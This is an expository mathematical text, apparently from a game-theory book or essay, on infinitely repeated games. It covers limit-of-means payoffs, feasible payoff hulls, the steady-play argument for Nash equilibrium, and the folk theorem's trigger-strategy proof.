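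|A_T(x) − A_T(y)| ≤ R × n(T) / T.

If x and y differ on only a finite number K of days, the right-hand side is at most RK/T, which tends to 0 as T grows. So if either average has a limit, the other has the same limit, and the two always have the same lower limit, upper limit and Banach limits. Under the average-difference rule, the player is indifferent between x and y and ranks them the same way against every other stream.

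The same inequality covers infinitely many altered days, as long as their share, n(T)/T, tends to 0. If the altered days are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, there are 20 of them in the first million days and 30 in the first billion. A player in the prisoner's dilemma could lose 5 points on every one of those days without changing the long-run average.

Sorin gives an example in which two players are friendly only on days whose number is prime. Primes make up about 7.8 per cent of the first million days and 5.1 per cent of the first billion, and their share keeps shrinking towards zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who cooperate only on prime days would therefore have the same long-run average payoff, 1 each, as players who never cooperate.

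The proof depends on payoffs being bounded, as they are whenever the stage game has finitely many outcomes. If payoffs could grow without limit, a payoff of T on day T for T = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zero on all other days, would keep the average between 1 and 2.

Indifference to infinitely many changes is stronger than indifference to finitely many. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues study payoffs that depend only on the tail of play, so no finite set of changes affects them. Both the upper limit of the averages and the upper limit of the daily payoffs, which is roughly the best payoff that keeps recurring, have this property. Suppose a stream pays 1 on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 on all other days. The upper limit of its daily payoffs is 1, but its long-run average is 0. A player who cares about the best recurring payoff would therefore prefer this stream to one that always pays 0, while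 a player who cares about the average would be indifferent between them.

No single day affects the average, so a player who cares only about the average has no reason to choose well on any particular day. This is a problem for the argument from steady play to equilibrium.

### A million days of nothing

Suppose one stream pays 1 every day, and another pays 0 for a million days and 1 on every day after that. The delayed stream's average after T days, for T of at least a million, is 1 − 1,000,000/T. It reaches ½ after two million days and 0.99 after a hundred million, and its limit is 1, the same as the first stream's. A player who ranks streams by the limit of means is therefore indifferent between the two, although the wait lasts more than 2,700 years.

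If the delayed stream paid 1.001 a day after the wait, the player would strictly prefer it to an immediate 1 a day. Its average would not overtake the other stream's for about a billion days, but payoffs over any finite number of days do not affect the limit. The player would therefore accept a wait of any fixed length for a permanent improvement, however small.

Such a player is still worth studying. The limit of means suits a relationship with no end in sight and no special days, because it treats all days alike and nobody has to decide how much less next year matters than this year. Some people do care overwhelmingly about the lasting outcome, such as members of an independence movement who accept decades of losses for a permanent state. The criterion also makes it easier to see what players can achieve by reacting to one another. A one-day gain from breaking an agreement counts for nothing,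 so the breach can help or hurt the player who commits it only through a lasting change in behaviour.

The limit of means also has a mathematical benefit. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that when payoffs depend only on the tail of play, opponents can hold a player to the same payoff level after every finite history, so the player's past gains and losses don't affect that level.

The obvious objection is that no actual player compares streams by the limit of means. A long human life lasts about 30,000 days, and because that is a finite stretch, nothing that happened in it would count for a player who did.

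A defender can reply that the infinite stream simplifies a long but finite one. This is reasonable for changes that take up a small share of the time. Ten days out of 10,000 can change a player's average by at most a thousandth of R, which many people would ignore. But the reply does not justify ignoring every finite stretch, because a million days is a small share only of a much longer period.

Under this criterion, even a player who lived forever could have no best strategy. Suppose player 2 in the prisoner's dilemma defects every day until player 1 first defects. If that happens on day n, player 2 then cooperates on all but one day in every n. Player 1 earns nothing while waiting, but afterwards can defect every day for an average of 5 − 4/n. Defecting for the first time on day 10 gives 4.6, and waiting until day 100 gives 4.96. Waiting one more day is always better because the days spent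 waiting don't lower the long-run average, but a player who waits forever gets 0.

Player 1 therefore has no best reply. Dargaj and Simonsen work out which two-player games allow strategies that leave the opponent without a best reply. Matching pennies with only pure strategies does not, because a player who can predict the other's coin can win every day. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who discounted later days even slightly would eventually stop waiting and defect.

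## How long-run averages relate to the payoffs of a single play

A player who judges a stream of payoffs by its long-run average also needs to know which averages a game can produce. That depends on the payoffs in the stage game. Let f_T(a) be the share of the first T days on which the players choose profile a. Player i's average payoff over those days is

A_T = sum over all profiles a of f_T(a) × uᵢ(a).

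The formula adds up the same payoffs as before, but groups the days by outcome. Suppose that in 100 days of the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperate on 50 days, player 1 defects alone on 20, and both defect on 30. Player 1 averages (50 × 4 + 20 × 5 + 30 × 1)/100 = 3.3, and player 2 averages (50 × 4 + 20 × 0 + 30 × 1)/100 = 2.3.

The same shares apply to both players, so the pair (3.3, 2.3) is a weighted average of the payoff pairs in the table. The set of all weighted averages of some points is their convex hull. With two players, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The average payoffs lie in the hull after any number of days, and any limit lies there too because the hull includes its edge. The points of the hull are commonly called the feasible payoffs, as in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025).

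Average payoffs that do not converge also stay inside the hull, but the pair of the players' lower limits can fall outside it. In matching pennies, the hull is the line segment from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). When the players win in alternating blocks of doubling length, each player's lower limit is −1/3, but the pair (−1/3, −1/3) is not on this segment.

### A schedule for every point of the hull

Conversely, players can reach every point of the hull as a long-run average without randomising. If the weights are rational, they can do this by repeating a cycle. For example, players in the prisoner's dilemma can average (3.3, 2.3) by repeating a ten-day cycle in which both cooperate on five days, player 1 defects alone on two, and both defect on three.

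Other points need a schedule that never repeats. Suppose both players cooperate on a share √2 − 1 of the days, about 41.4 per cent, and both defect on the rest. Each then averages 3√2 − 2, or about 2.243. No repeating cycle can produce this average, because a cycle of whole-number payoffs always has a rational average and 3√2 − 2 is irrational.

A simple rule produces it. On each day T, the players multiply each profile's target share by T, subtract the number of days they have already played that profile, and play the profile with the largest difference. In this example, they cooperate on days 2, 4, 7, 9, 11, 14 and so on. After 1,000 days, they have cooperated 414 times, and each player's average payoff is 2.242.

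The rule works for any number of profiles and any target shares. Before the players choose on day T, the shortfalls add up to T − (T − 1) = 1, so the largest is positive. Playing that profile reduces its shortfall by 1, so no profile gets more than one day ahead of its target. With m profiles, none can therefore fall more than m − 1 days behind. Each profile's actual share then differs from its target by at most m/T, which tends to 0 as T grows.

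Aumann stated in 1960 that players can divide the days in any proportions, but left out the proof as not difficult. Sorin proves that the long-run payoffs of the repeated game are exactly the points in the convex hull of the single-play payoffs, using cycles that come ever closer to the target payoff in successive blocks of days. Sorin also points out that when players follow a schedule instead of randomising, everyone can see at once when a player departs from the plan. If a player is supposed to toss a fair coin each day, three heads in a row don't show that the player broke the agreement.

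### The hull of the prisoner's dilemma

On a graph with player 1's average on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis, the hull of the prisoner's dilemma is a rhombus. Its lowest point is (5, 0), on the right, and its leftmost point is (0, 5). Joint defection is the corner at (1, 1), nearest the origin, and joint cooperation is the opposite corner at (4, 4). A pair of averages (x, y) lies in the hull exactly when

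5 ≤ 4x + y ≤ 20 and 5 ≤ x + 4y ≤ 20.

These inequalities show the most one player can average, given the other's average. If player 1 averages 4½, for example, player 2 can average at most 2. The players reach these averages if both cooperate on half the days and player 1 alone defects on the other half. The hull contains all the average payoffs the players could achieve together, including some that a player would not accept, so only some of its points are equilibrium payoffs of the repeated game.

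The hull has parallel sides because the payoffs in Aumann's table add up in a simple way. Whatever the partner does, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 4. If player 1 cooperates on a share p of the days and player 2 on a share q, their averages are

(1 − p + 4q, 1 − q + 4p).

The averages depend on how often each player cooperates, but not on whether they cooperate on the same days. The centre of the rhombus, (2½, 2½), requires each player to cooperate half the time. They can do so by alternating between joint cooperation and joint defection or by taking turns to defect. Which pattern they followed cannot be inferred from the average payoffs.

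### Independent mixing and the law of large numbers

They can also reach the centre if each tosses a fair coin every day to decide whether to cooperate. More generally, suppose each player uses a stationary mixed strategy, with the same probabilities every day, and draws independently of the others. The probability of a profile a on any day, σ(a), is then the product of the probabilities of its actions. Player i's expected payoff from a single play is

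uᵢ(σ) = sum over all profiles a of σ(a) × uᵢ(a).

This is the earlier formula with probabilities in place of shares of days. The strong law of large numbers implies that, with probability one, the share of days on which each profile occurs tends to that profile's probability, so each player's realised average tends to uᵢ(σ).

When both players in the prisoner's dilemma toss fair coins, each receives 0, 1, 4 or 5 with equal probability. The expected payoff is 2½, and the standard deviation of one day's payoff is slightly over 2. The average over 100 days therefore typically differs from 2½ by about 0.2, and the average over 10,000 days by about 0.02.

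Play must be independent from day to day for the long-run average to approach the expected payoff of a single play. The two hunters who let a single coin toss decide their hunting forever each have an expected payoff of 1½, but their averages never approach it because every day repeats the same outcome.

Even with fresh tosses, the law does not guarantee the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that probability one is not certainty, since a fair coin could land heads every time. The law also applies only to averages. In matching pennies with two fair coins, a player's average is typically about 0.1 away from 0 after 100 days and 0.01 after 10,000 days, while the total's typical distance from 0 grows from about 10 points to about 100.

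### Does the long run tell anyone how to choose once?

The law gives expected payoff a concrete meaning as a long-run average. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can average 2½ points a day over the long run, even though nobody can receive that amount on any single day. Suppose a player must choose one mixed strategy to use every day, faces opponents who also never change theirs, and cares only about the long-run average. That player should choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff in the stage game.

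This does not give someone who will play only once a reason to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people choose a career or a spouse a few times at most, and that the odds and outcomes differ each time. A player who gets a bad result in a single play has no later plays to make up for it, whatever the long-run average would have been.

Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* discusses people who refuse a favourable bet but agree to a long enough series of such bets. Over lunch he had offered colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One turned down a single toss but said he would accept a hundred. The expected gain from a hundred tosses is $5,000, and the chance of losing money overall is less than one in 2,000. But the largest possible loss rises from $100 to $10,000.

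Samuelson regarded the colleague's reasoning as a fallacy. If someone maximises expected utility and would refuse the bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to, he would do better to skip the last toss, whatever had happened before. The same argument then applies to the toss before it, and so on back to the first. The colleague may not have been such a person, since he might have accepted single bets once he was richer. But the law of large numbers alone does not show that he should accept the series, because it describes the average gain per toss, while his wealth would depend on the total gain.

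A defender of the long-run argument can reply that even a one-time choice is one of many a person makes in a lifetime. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* shows that these choices need not be identical. If they are independent and none has vastly higher stakes than the rest, their total utility is likely to be close to the sum of their expected utilities.

That condition on the stakes rules out some tempting sequences of bets. In an example from the same essay, a gambler starts with £1 and can bet everything on each toss of a fair coin, tripling the money on heads and losing it all on tails. Each bet raises expected wealth by half, so after ten tosses it is almost £58. But the chance of having any money left is one in 1,024, and a gambler who keeps betting everything is practically certain to end with nothing. Repeated games with a fixed stage game avoid this problem because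 one day's result does not change the next day's stakes.

Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* considers how far the reply holds. A donor can either cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of curing 101 people. A risk-averse donor whose utility from curing v people is ln(v + 1) prefers the certain cure, which has a utility of 0.69, to the gamble, which has an expected utility of 0.05. But if the donor will face the same choice 10,000 times, always taking the gamble has a higher expected utility, 9.22 against 9.21 for always taking the certain cure.

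But Wilkinson shows that risk-averse and risk-neutral choice differ in some important cases. If the gamble were a fair coin toss between curing two people and curing nobody, it would cure one person on average, the same as the certain option, and a risk-averse donor would prefer certainty however often the choice came up. The two approaches can also disagree when the stakes are high or when few decisions remain. A game that strangers play once for high stakes is therefore among the cases the long-run argument covers least well.

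A better reason to use expected payoffs in a single play doesn't depend on repetition. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms, the outcomes can be assigned numbers so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. If the payoffs in a game are these numbers, they already reflect the player's attitude to risk. Critics can still reject the axioms.

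The axioms behind these payoffs concern single lotteries and do not imply that a player values a sequence of results by their average. Winning ten prizes of $1 million, for instance, may be worth much less to a player than ten times the value of winning one. The limit of means therefore adds an assumption about how players value streams of payoffs.

### Taking turns

Independent mixing can reach every point of the hull in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in every game. In the battle of the sexes, for example, two people want to spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers a concert and player 2 prefers a film.

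| | Concert | Film |
|---|---|---|
| **Concert** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Film** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Going to the concert together and going to the film together are both equilibria. In the third equilibrium, each player chooses their own favourite with probability ⅔. They then meet on only 4/9 of the evenings, equally often at the concert and the film, so each averages a payoff of 4/9 × 1½ = ⅔. If they instead alternate between the concert and the film, they meet every evening and each averages 1½.

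No pair of independent mixed strategies gives both players an average of 1½, whether or not the pair is an equilibrium. The payoffs add up to 3 when the players meet and 0 when they don't, so to average 1½ each they must meet every time. If either player randomizes, they will sometimes miss each other, so both must always go to the same place, where one gets 2 and the other 1.

The exact limits are easy to calculate. Let a be the probability that both go to the concert and b the probability that both go to the film. If player 1 chooses the concert with probability p and player 2 with probability q, then a = pq and b = (1 − p)(1 − q), which implies

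√a + √b ≤ 1.

A schedule only has to satisfy a + b ≤ 1. If the players mix independently and receive equal payoffs, then a = b and neither probability can exceed ¼, so the highest equal payoff is 3 × ¼ = ¾. They reach it by each tossing a fair coin. This gives both players more than the mixed equilibrium does, but half as much as taking turns.

A coin that both players could see would also let them meet every time, giving each an expected payoff of 1½ even in a single play. When they play day after day, they can use the date instead, once they settle who goes first. They can do that by choosing at random until they happen to meet, then alternating. If each uses a fair coin, the first meeting takes two days on average, and this delay does not affect their long-run averages. Each evening's plan is also an equilibrium of the single game, so neither would gain by going elsewhere that evening.

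Sorin (1986), in *On Repeated Games with Complete Information*, uses a similar game to study which average payoffs players can reach in a finite number of days. Player 1 gets 1 point if both choose the first action, player 2 gets 1 point if both choose the second, and otherwise neither gets anything. Over two days the players can average ½ each by taking turns, but over three days they cannot. Averaging ½ each requires one of them to score every day, so they must fix every choice in advance, and three days cannot be divided equally between two players. Sorin notes that when two players have two actions each, either independent mixing in a single play already reaches every point of the hull or no finite number of days is enough. With infinitely many days, the players can reach every point.

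Taking turns does not always expand the range of possible payoffs. In Aumann's game of turns, each player averages 3 when player 2 alternates between giving the 6 away and keeping it, but each would also average 3 if player 2 tossed a fair coin every day. Independent mixing can reach every point of the triangle whose corners are the game's three outcomes, (6, 0), (0, 6) and (2, 1), because player 2's choice matters only after player 1 has handed over the decision.

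Aumann proves that in every game where the players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, independent mixing can achieve any expected payoffs that a shared random device can. This is not true of the battle of the sexes, where each player has to choose without seeing the other's choice.

### Zero-sum games

Repetition makes the least difference when two players' interests directly conflict. In matching pennies, a schedule can produce any average for player 1 from −1 to 1, with player 2 receiving the negative of that. But each player can guarantee an average of 0 by tossing a fair coin every day, whatever the other does.

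Since each player can secure 0 and their averages add up to 0 whenever they converge, every equilibrium of the repeated game gives both players 0. The argument extends to any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. The value of such a game is the highest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee, which is also the lowest that player 2 can hold player 1 to. Each player can secure this value in the long run by repeating an optimal mixed strategy, so the repeated game has the same value as the stage game. Sorin calls the zero-sum case trivial for this reason.

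This protection also holds with high probability over a finite number of days. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* uses Azuma's inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of random amounts drifts far from zero when each has an expected value of zero given the past. It implies that the chance of averaging more than ε below the value over k days shrinks exponentially as k grows. In matching pennies, the chance is at most e^(−ε²k/2). A player who tosses a fair coin therefore has a less than 0.7 per cent chance of averaging −0.1 or worse over 1,000 days, and a less than one in a billion billion chance over 10,000.

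In repeated matching pennies, the average stays the same, but a schedule cannot replace the coin as it can in the game of turns. Suppose player 2 follows a rule that determines each day's side from the date and everything that has happened so far. However complicated the rule, a player 1 who knows it can calculate the next side, match it every day and average 1. Aumann uses this argument to show that no equilibrium of the repeated game consists of two such rules.

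## The argument from steady play to equilibrium

Against an opponent who follows a rule, a player gains by working out the rule. Against an opponent who tosses the same coin every day, there is nothing to work out except the odds. The usual case for equilibrium play concerns opponents of this simpler kind, and it rests on four premises about each player i:

1. The others' play is stationary. Every day they take each action with the same probabilities, independently of one another and of what happened on other days.
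2. Player i has learned those probabilities from the frequencies of past play.
3. Player i's own actions do not change how the others play.
4. Player i wants the highest possible long-run average payoff.

Steady play is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Otherwise some player would know that they could raise their average payoff by switching permanently to a better action, so play would not remain steady.

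Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, makes the argument using large populations like those in Nash's mass-action passage. If play settles down so that everyone in a given position always takes the same action, each person knows what the others will do. Each person then faces an ordinary decision problem, and its solution is a best reply to the others' actions.

### The best one-shot reply is a ceiling

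The mathematical core of the argument is that no strategy, however complicated, can beat stationary opponents by more than the best single action does. Let σ₋ᵢ be the others' mixed strategies, and let M be the highest expected payoff that player i can get against them in a single play:

M = max over a of uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ).

Whatever strategy player i uses in the repeated game, with probability one the upper limit of i's average payoff is at most M.

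To prove this, let xₜ be player i's payoff on day t, and let eₜ be its expected value given the history and i's action that day. The other players draw their actions from σ₋ᵢ each day, independently of the history, so if i takes action a, then eₜ = uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ), which is at most M. Let zₜ = xₜ − eₜ be the part of the payoff due to luck. The average payoff over T days is the average of the eₜ plus the average of the zₜ. The first average never exceeds M, so it remains to show that the second tends to 0 as T grows.

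Given the past, each zₜ has an expected value of zero. As in Aumann's proof about repeating an optimal strategy, the strong law of large numbers then implies that the average luck tends to zero with probability one, which completes the argument.

The subtraction that Aumann and Sorin use to get a lower bound on a player's average payoff gives an upper bound here, because it is the opponents who don't adapt.

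Suppose player 2 in matching pennies shows heads 60 per cent of the time. Player 1 expects 0.2 from heads and −0.2 from tails. Systems such as switching sides after two losses in a row, or staying with a side while it wins, affect player 1's average only through f, the share of days on which player 1 shows heads. If f settles, the average tends to 0.4f − 0.2. If player 1 copies player 2's frequency and shows heads on 60 per cent of days, the average is only 0.04. Player 1 can average at most 0.2, by showing heads on nearly every day.

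### Stationary equilibria and stage equilibria

Now suppose that every player i uses a stationary strategy σᵢ. By the law of large numbers, i's average payoff tends to uᵢ(σ).

If σ is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, then uᵢ(σ) = M for every player i. No deviation can raise the upper limit of i's average payoff above M, so the strategies pass Aumann's upper test and therefore his lower test as well. If σ is not a Nash equilibrium, some player i has an action a with uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(σ). If i plays a every day, i's average payoff converges to uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) with probability one, so i gains even when judged by the lower limit of the average. Playing σ every day is therefore an equilibrium of the repeated game under the limit of means exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

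In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who cooperate with probability c every day each average 1 + 3c. A player who switches to constant defection averages 1 + 4c, so both players have a reason to switch unless c = 0.

Repeating a stage equilibrium every day is still an equilibrium when players remember everything, because the ceiling applies to every strategy that player i might switch to, including those that use the whole history. Memory would help player i only against opponents who react to the past or follow a pattern. It also creates new equilibria, in which several players react to one another.

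### Why would play be steady?

The proof assumes that opponents are stationary and, like Nash's mass-action argument, does not explain how they became so. It can rule out steady states that are not equilibria, but it does not select among the equilibria that remain. In the stag hunt, two populations of hunters who have always hunted hares satisfy all four premises, though everyone would be better off if they all hunted stag.

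Stable frequencies are not enough either. Suppose that in matching pennies, player 1 copies player 2's choice from the day before, and player 2 plays the opposite of player 1's choice from the day before.

| Day | Player 1 | Player 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Player 1 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | Player 2 |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | Player 1 |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | Player 2 |

Day 5 repeats day 1, and the cycle goes on forever. Each player shows heads on half the days, and each of the four outcomes occurs on a quarter of them, as in the mixed equilibrium. But player 1 could win every day from now on by alternating heads and tails, because player 2 always plays the opposite of player 1's last choice. Someone who counted only frequencies would mistake this cycle for equilibrium play.

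The players' choices on the same day must be independent too. Osborne gives a game in which they need not be:

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **C** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that every day a random device picks (B, B), (B, C) or (C, B) with equal probability and privately tells each player only their own action. A player told to choose B knows that the other is equally likely to choose B or C, so B gives an expected 4 and C gives 3½. A player told to choose C knows that the other will choose B, so C gives 7 and B gives 6. Both players therefore do better by obeying, and each averages 5. This is a correlated equilibrium, a distribution over outcomes in which no player gains by departing from the action drawn for them.

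In this arrangement each player chooses B on two-thirds of the days, as in the game's mixed Nash equilibrium. But in that equilibrium each player averages only 4⅔, because both choose C on one day in nine, which never happens with the device. So play can follow the same probabilities every day, independently of other days, and leave no player wanting to change, yet not be a Nash equilibrium. The premise that players choose independently of each other excludes such play, and that premise is plausible only if they share no signals.

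When opponents are stationary, a patient player can learn the odds without lowering the long-run average payoff. Player i can try out the actions in turn on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and on all other days use the action with the highest average payoff in those trials. With probability one, the action chosen this way is eventually always a best reply, and the trials are too rare to affect the long-run average, which reaches M. Learning is much harder when the others are learning at the same time.

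### Patience and reactions

If the others' strategies are stationary, the others won't react to player i. But players observe only what others have done, not their strategies. Suppose two pairs have each cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 days. Their records are identical, but in one pair both players would cooperate whatever happened, while in the other both would defect forever after a single defection. A player who treats the frequency of cooperation as fixed expects to average 5 by defecting. That is correct in the first pair, but in the second, defecting yields 5 for one day and at most 1 a day afterwards. A player could find out which pair they were in only by defecting.

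Osborne answers this difficulty by saying that in large populations, the chance of meeting the same opponent twice is too low to enter anyone's calculations. With 10,000 people in each population, someone who played every day for 30 years would meet any given opponent about once. Under the limit of means, though, the game never ends, and the same two people meet infinitely often, on average once every 10,000 days. The premise then depends on the players' anonymity rather than on the size of the population.

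When the same two players meet every day, the third and fourth premises are hard to reconcile. The owners of the mineral springs in Cournot's example could treat each other's output as given because they considered only the current day. A player who wants the highest long-run average looks beyond the current day, and so has more reason than they did to ask how the other will respond. Such a player could still take the other's play as given, either by not knowing how the other reacts or by knowing that the other does not react. But a player who satisfies the fourth premise cannot be short-sighted, and short-sightedness is what makes the third premise believable in the fresh-day reading.

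### Why keep to the exact mixture?

In a mixed equilibrium, all the actions in a player's mix have the same expected payoff, so a player has, in Osborne's words, "no positive reason to choose her equilibrium strategy". Repetition extends this indifference to more strategies. If player 2 tosses a fair coin every day in matching pennies, every strategy for player 1 in the repeated game, including always playing heads, has a long-run average payoff of 0.

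The argument from steady play assumes that the opponent is stationary and so does not respond to player 1's behaviour. Under that assumption, player 1 risks nothing by abandoning the mixture and showing heads every day. An alert opponent would notice and switch to tails, and player 1 would soon lose, but the argument excludes such opponents.

In the population reading, no individual has to keep to a mixture. But each is still indifferent between the actions in use, so individual payoffs don't keep the share of the population playing each action at its equilibrium level.

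John Harsanyi proposed a stronger remedy in 1973. He supposed that payoffs vary slightly at random from one play to the next, and that each player knows their own payoffs exactly but not the others'. Each player then usually has a single best action, which depends on their payoffs that day. As the variations shrink to zero, the frequencies of these actions approach a mixed equilibrium of the original game, and almost every mixed equilibrium arises this way.

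For example, in the version of matching pennies where player 1 wins 2 for matching on heads, the equilibrium has player 1 showing heads half the time and player 2 showing heads 40 per cent of the time. Suppose that each day each player also gets a small bonus for showing heads, which only that player can see and which is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. In equilibrium, player 1 now shows heads whenever the bonus is above about −0.001, and player 2 does so whenever it is above about 0.02. Player 1 therefore shows heads on 50.5 per cent of days and player 2 on just over 40 per cent. Neither player tosses a coin, because the bonus gives each a small but real reason for every choice. Player 1 would average about 0.025 less by ignoring the bonus and always showing the same side.

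This largely removes the indifference, provided that the variations exist, stay private and are fresh each day. If player 2's taste for heads lasted for a month, player 1 could learn to predict it. Even with the bonuses, player 1 could ignore them on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on without lowering the long-run average, so under the limit of means Harsanyi's remedy gives a player a reason to get the frequencies right but no reason to choose well on any one day.

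### A costless day

That last difficulty affects the whole argument, including games where nobody is indifferent. Suppose player 2 in the prisoner's dilemma defects every day. Player 1 also defects, except on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when player 1 cooperates and gets 0 instead of 1. Because these days become ever rarer, they don't lower player 1's long-run average payoff.

The two plans form an equilibrium of the repeated game. Player 1 averages 1, the most anyone can average against a constant defector, and player 2 can't do better than to defect every day because player 1 ignores what player 2 does. Yet on infinitely many days player 1 takes an action that is worse than the alternative whatever player 2 does. The case for defecting is as clear here as in any stage game, but a player who cares only about the long-run average has no reason to defect today.

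More generally, in any finite game, the players can plan to choose any action profile on any one day and repeat a stage equilibrium on all the others, whatever happens. Nobody can raise their long-run average by deviating, so this is an equilibrium of the repeated game. It involves no threats or rewards, since the plans depend only on the date. On day 1 of the prisoner's dilemma, both players might cooperate, both might defect, or one might exploit the other. An observer who knew only that the players were in some equilibrium of the repeated game could not rule out any action profile on that day.

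It is possible to say exactly what the criterion does require of such plans. Suppose that each player's choice depends only on the date and on fresh, independent random draws, and that the planned averages converge. Let gᵢ(t) be the amount by which player i's best reply on day t would beat i's planned choice in expected payoff. By the same subtraction of luck as before, the most that i can gain in the long run comes from making the best reply every day, and over T days it adds

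(gᵢ(1) + gᵢ(2) + … + gᵢ(T)) / T

to the average, apart from luck. The plans pass Aumann's upper test exactly when this quantity tends to 0 for every player. Since gᵢ(t) is never negative, this means that for any ε > 0, the share of days on which someone could gain more than ε must shrink to zero. Play has to be close to a stage equilibrium on almost all days, and on the remaining days the players may do anything.

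This freedom did not show up in the equivalence for stationary strategies, because a stationary strategy cannot treat one day differently from the others. Someone who cooperates with a fixed probability of 1 per cent does so on 1 per cent of all days, which lowers the average. A good average therefore implies a good choice today only if the player's own plan is stationary. Applying the four premises to every player assumes that everyone's play is stationary, but their payoffs give them no reason to play that way.

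### Frequencies or single days?

One can accept the objection and hold that game theorists' predictions were always about frequencies. We can't use a mixed equilibrium to predict which side of the coin will show today, and nobody considers that a flaw. Likewise, the prediction for the prisoner's dilemma between unresponsive players would be that they cooperate on a negligible share of the days. Cooperation on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on fits that prediction.

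This is a reasonable reply from someone who studies long-running regularities, such as the routes that commuters take. But no finite record can contradict a claim about a limit. A pair who cooperate for a million days and then defect forever have a long-run frequency of cooperation of zero. So a usable prediction has to set a tolerance. For example, a player who will give up no more than 0.01 a day on average over 10,000 days can cooperate with a constant defector on at most 100 of them.

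With this reply, the argument also no longer explains how strangers who meet only once behave, which it was supposed to do. An exceptional day would be very unlikely if their meeting were like a day drawn at random from a long series. But strangers who have just met are more like players on day 1, and the exceptional days can cluster at the start. In the example, four of the first ten days are exceptional, but only seven of the first hundred are.

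How much this matters depends on the purpose of the theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes game theory as a predictive theory from game theory as a theory of rationality, which recommends what players should do. Frequencies may be enough for prediction, but they are useless as advice, because a player who asks what to do today learns only that he should defect on almost every day. Rubinstein rejects the predictive reading and sees game theory as an inquiry into the concepts that people use in social reasoning. He holds that a strategy includes the considerations behind the plan, but this doesn't supply a reason to defect on a particular day. The thought that one day makes no difference to the average supports cooperating on day 8 as much as defecting.

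The other way to meet the objection is to require each day's choice to be a best reply to what the others are expected to do that day. This can be an extra rule, or it can follow from a different preference over payoff streams. Under the overtaking criterion, a player prefers one stream to another if its running total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed positive amount. Against a constant defector, a player who cooperates only on day 8 stays 1 point behind the total from always defecting, so that one day matters even though the criterion treats all days alike. When opponents randomise, the comparison has to use expected totals because realised totals fluctuate too much. Discounting later payoffs has a similar effect. If a payoff's weight is multiplied by 0.99 for each day of delay, cooperating on day 8 is equivalent to losing 0.93 points on day 1.

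With either preference, the best plan against stationary opponents is to make a best reply every day, and stationary equilibria still correspond exactly to stage equilibria. This is the better answer because it also applies to a single play, but it requires dropping the limit of means. A player who makes a best reply on each of infinitely many days to improve that day's payoff would make the same choice if there were only one day. Repetition then contributes only a well-founded belief about what the others will do. That belief is still useful, since the two hunters lacked it when each had to guess whether the other would chase the deer.

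The rule of playing the best reply to each day's expected play is sound only if nobody reacts to earlier play. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and never afterward, defecting is the best reply on any single day, but a player who follows the rule gets a long-run average payoff of 1 instead of 4.

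## When players remember: why almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

Two players who play the prisoner's dilemma forever can cooperate in equilibrium, although cooperation is not an equilibrium of the stage game. Each cooperates until the other defects, and never afterwards. Defecting is still the better action on any given day, but it lowers a player's long-run average because the other player stops cooperating. According to the folk theorem, if players see and remember everything and care only about their long-run averages, such threats can sustain almost any pattern of play in equilibrium. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it.

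### The folk theorem and its proof

A payoff vector w is individually rational if wᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every player i, where vᵢ is i's minmax value. Under the limit of means, the folk theorem is this:

A payoff vector is a Nash equilibrium payoff of the repeated game exactly when it is feasible and individually rational.

The proof starts with an equilibrium whose long-run average payoffs are w. These payoffs are feasible because average payoffs always lie in the convex hull of the single-play payoffs. Now suppose that wᵢ < vᵢ for some player i. If i knows the others' strategies, i can work out, after any history, how likely each of their actions is today. By the definition of vᵢ, some action then gives i an expected payoff of at least vᵢ, and i can choose such an action every day. By the strong law of large numbers, the lower limit of i's average payoff is then at least vᵢ with probability one. Player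 i therefore gains by deviating, even by the pessimistic test, so w cannot be an equilibrium payoff.

In Aumann's version of this step, player i does not need to know what the others plan. Aumann lets the others randomise jointly, so they act like a single opponent in a zero-sum game. Player i then has a mixed strategy that secures vᵢ whatever they do, and can keep repeating it. If the others can only randomise separately, player i may be unable to secure the minmax value without knowing their strategies.

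For the converse, take any feasible and individually rational w. The players can reach w without randomising, by following a schedule that fixes an action profile for each day. Let each of them use this trigger strategy:

1. Follow the schedule as long as everyone else has followed it.
2. If anyone departs from it, let j be the first to do so, or the lowest-numbered if several depart on the same day. From the next day on, everyone except j uses the mixture that holds j to vⱼ, every day and forever.

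If nobody departs, the averages converge to w. If j departs alone on day n, the payoffs up to day n have no effect on j's long-run average. On every later day, j's opponents repeat the same mixture whatever j does. Against such opponents, no strategy does better in the long run than repeating the best single action, so with probability one the upper limit of j's average is at most vⱼ, which is no more than wⱼ. Player j therefore does not gain even by the optimistic test, and the strategies are an equilibrium.

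The rule for several departures on the same day can be anything, because a Nash equilibrium only has to deter players from departing alone. The fixed schedule matters more, since it lets everyone see a departure immediately.

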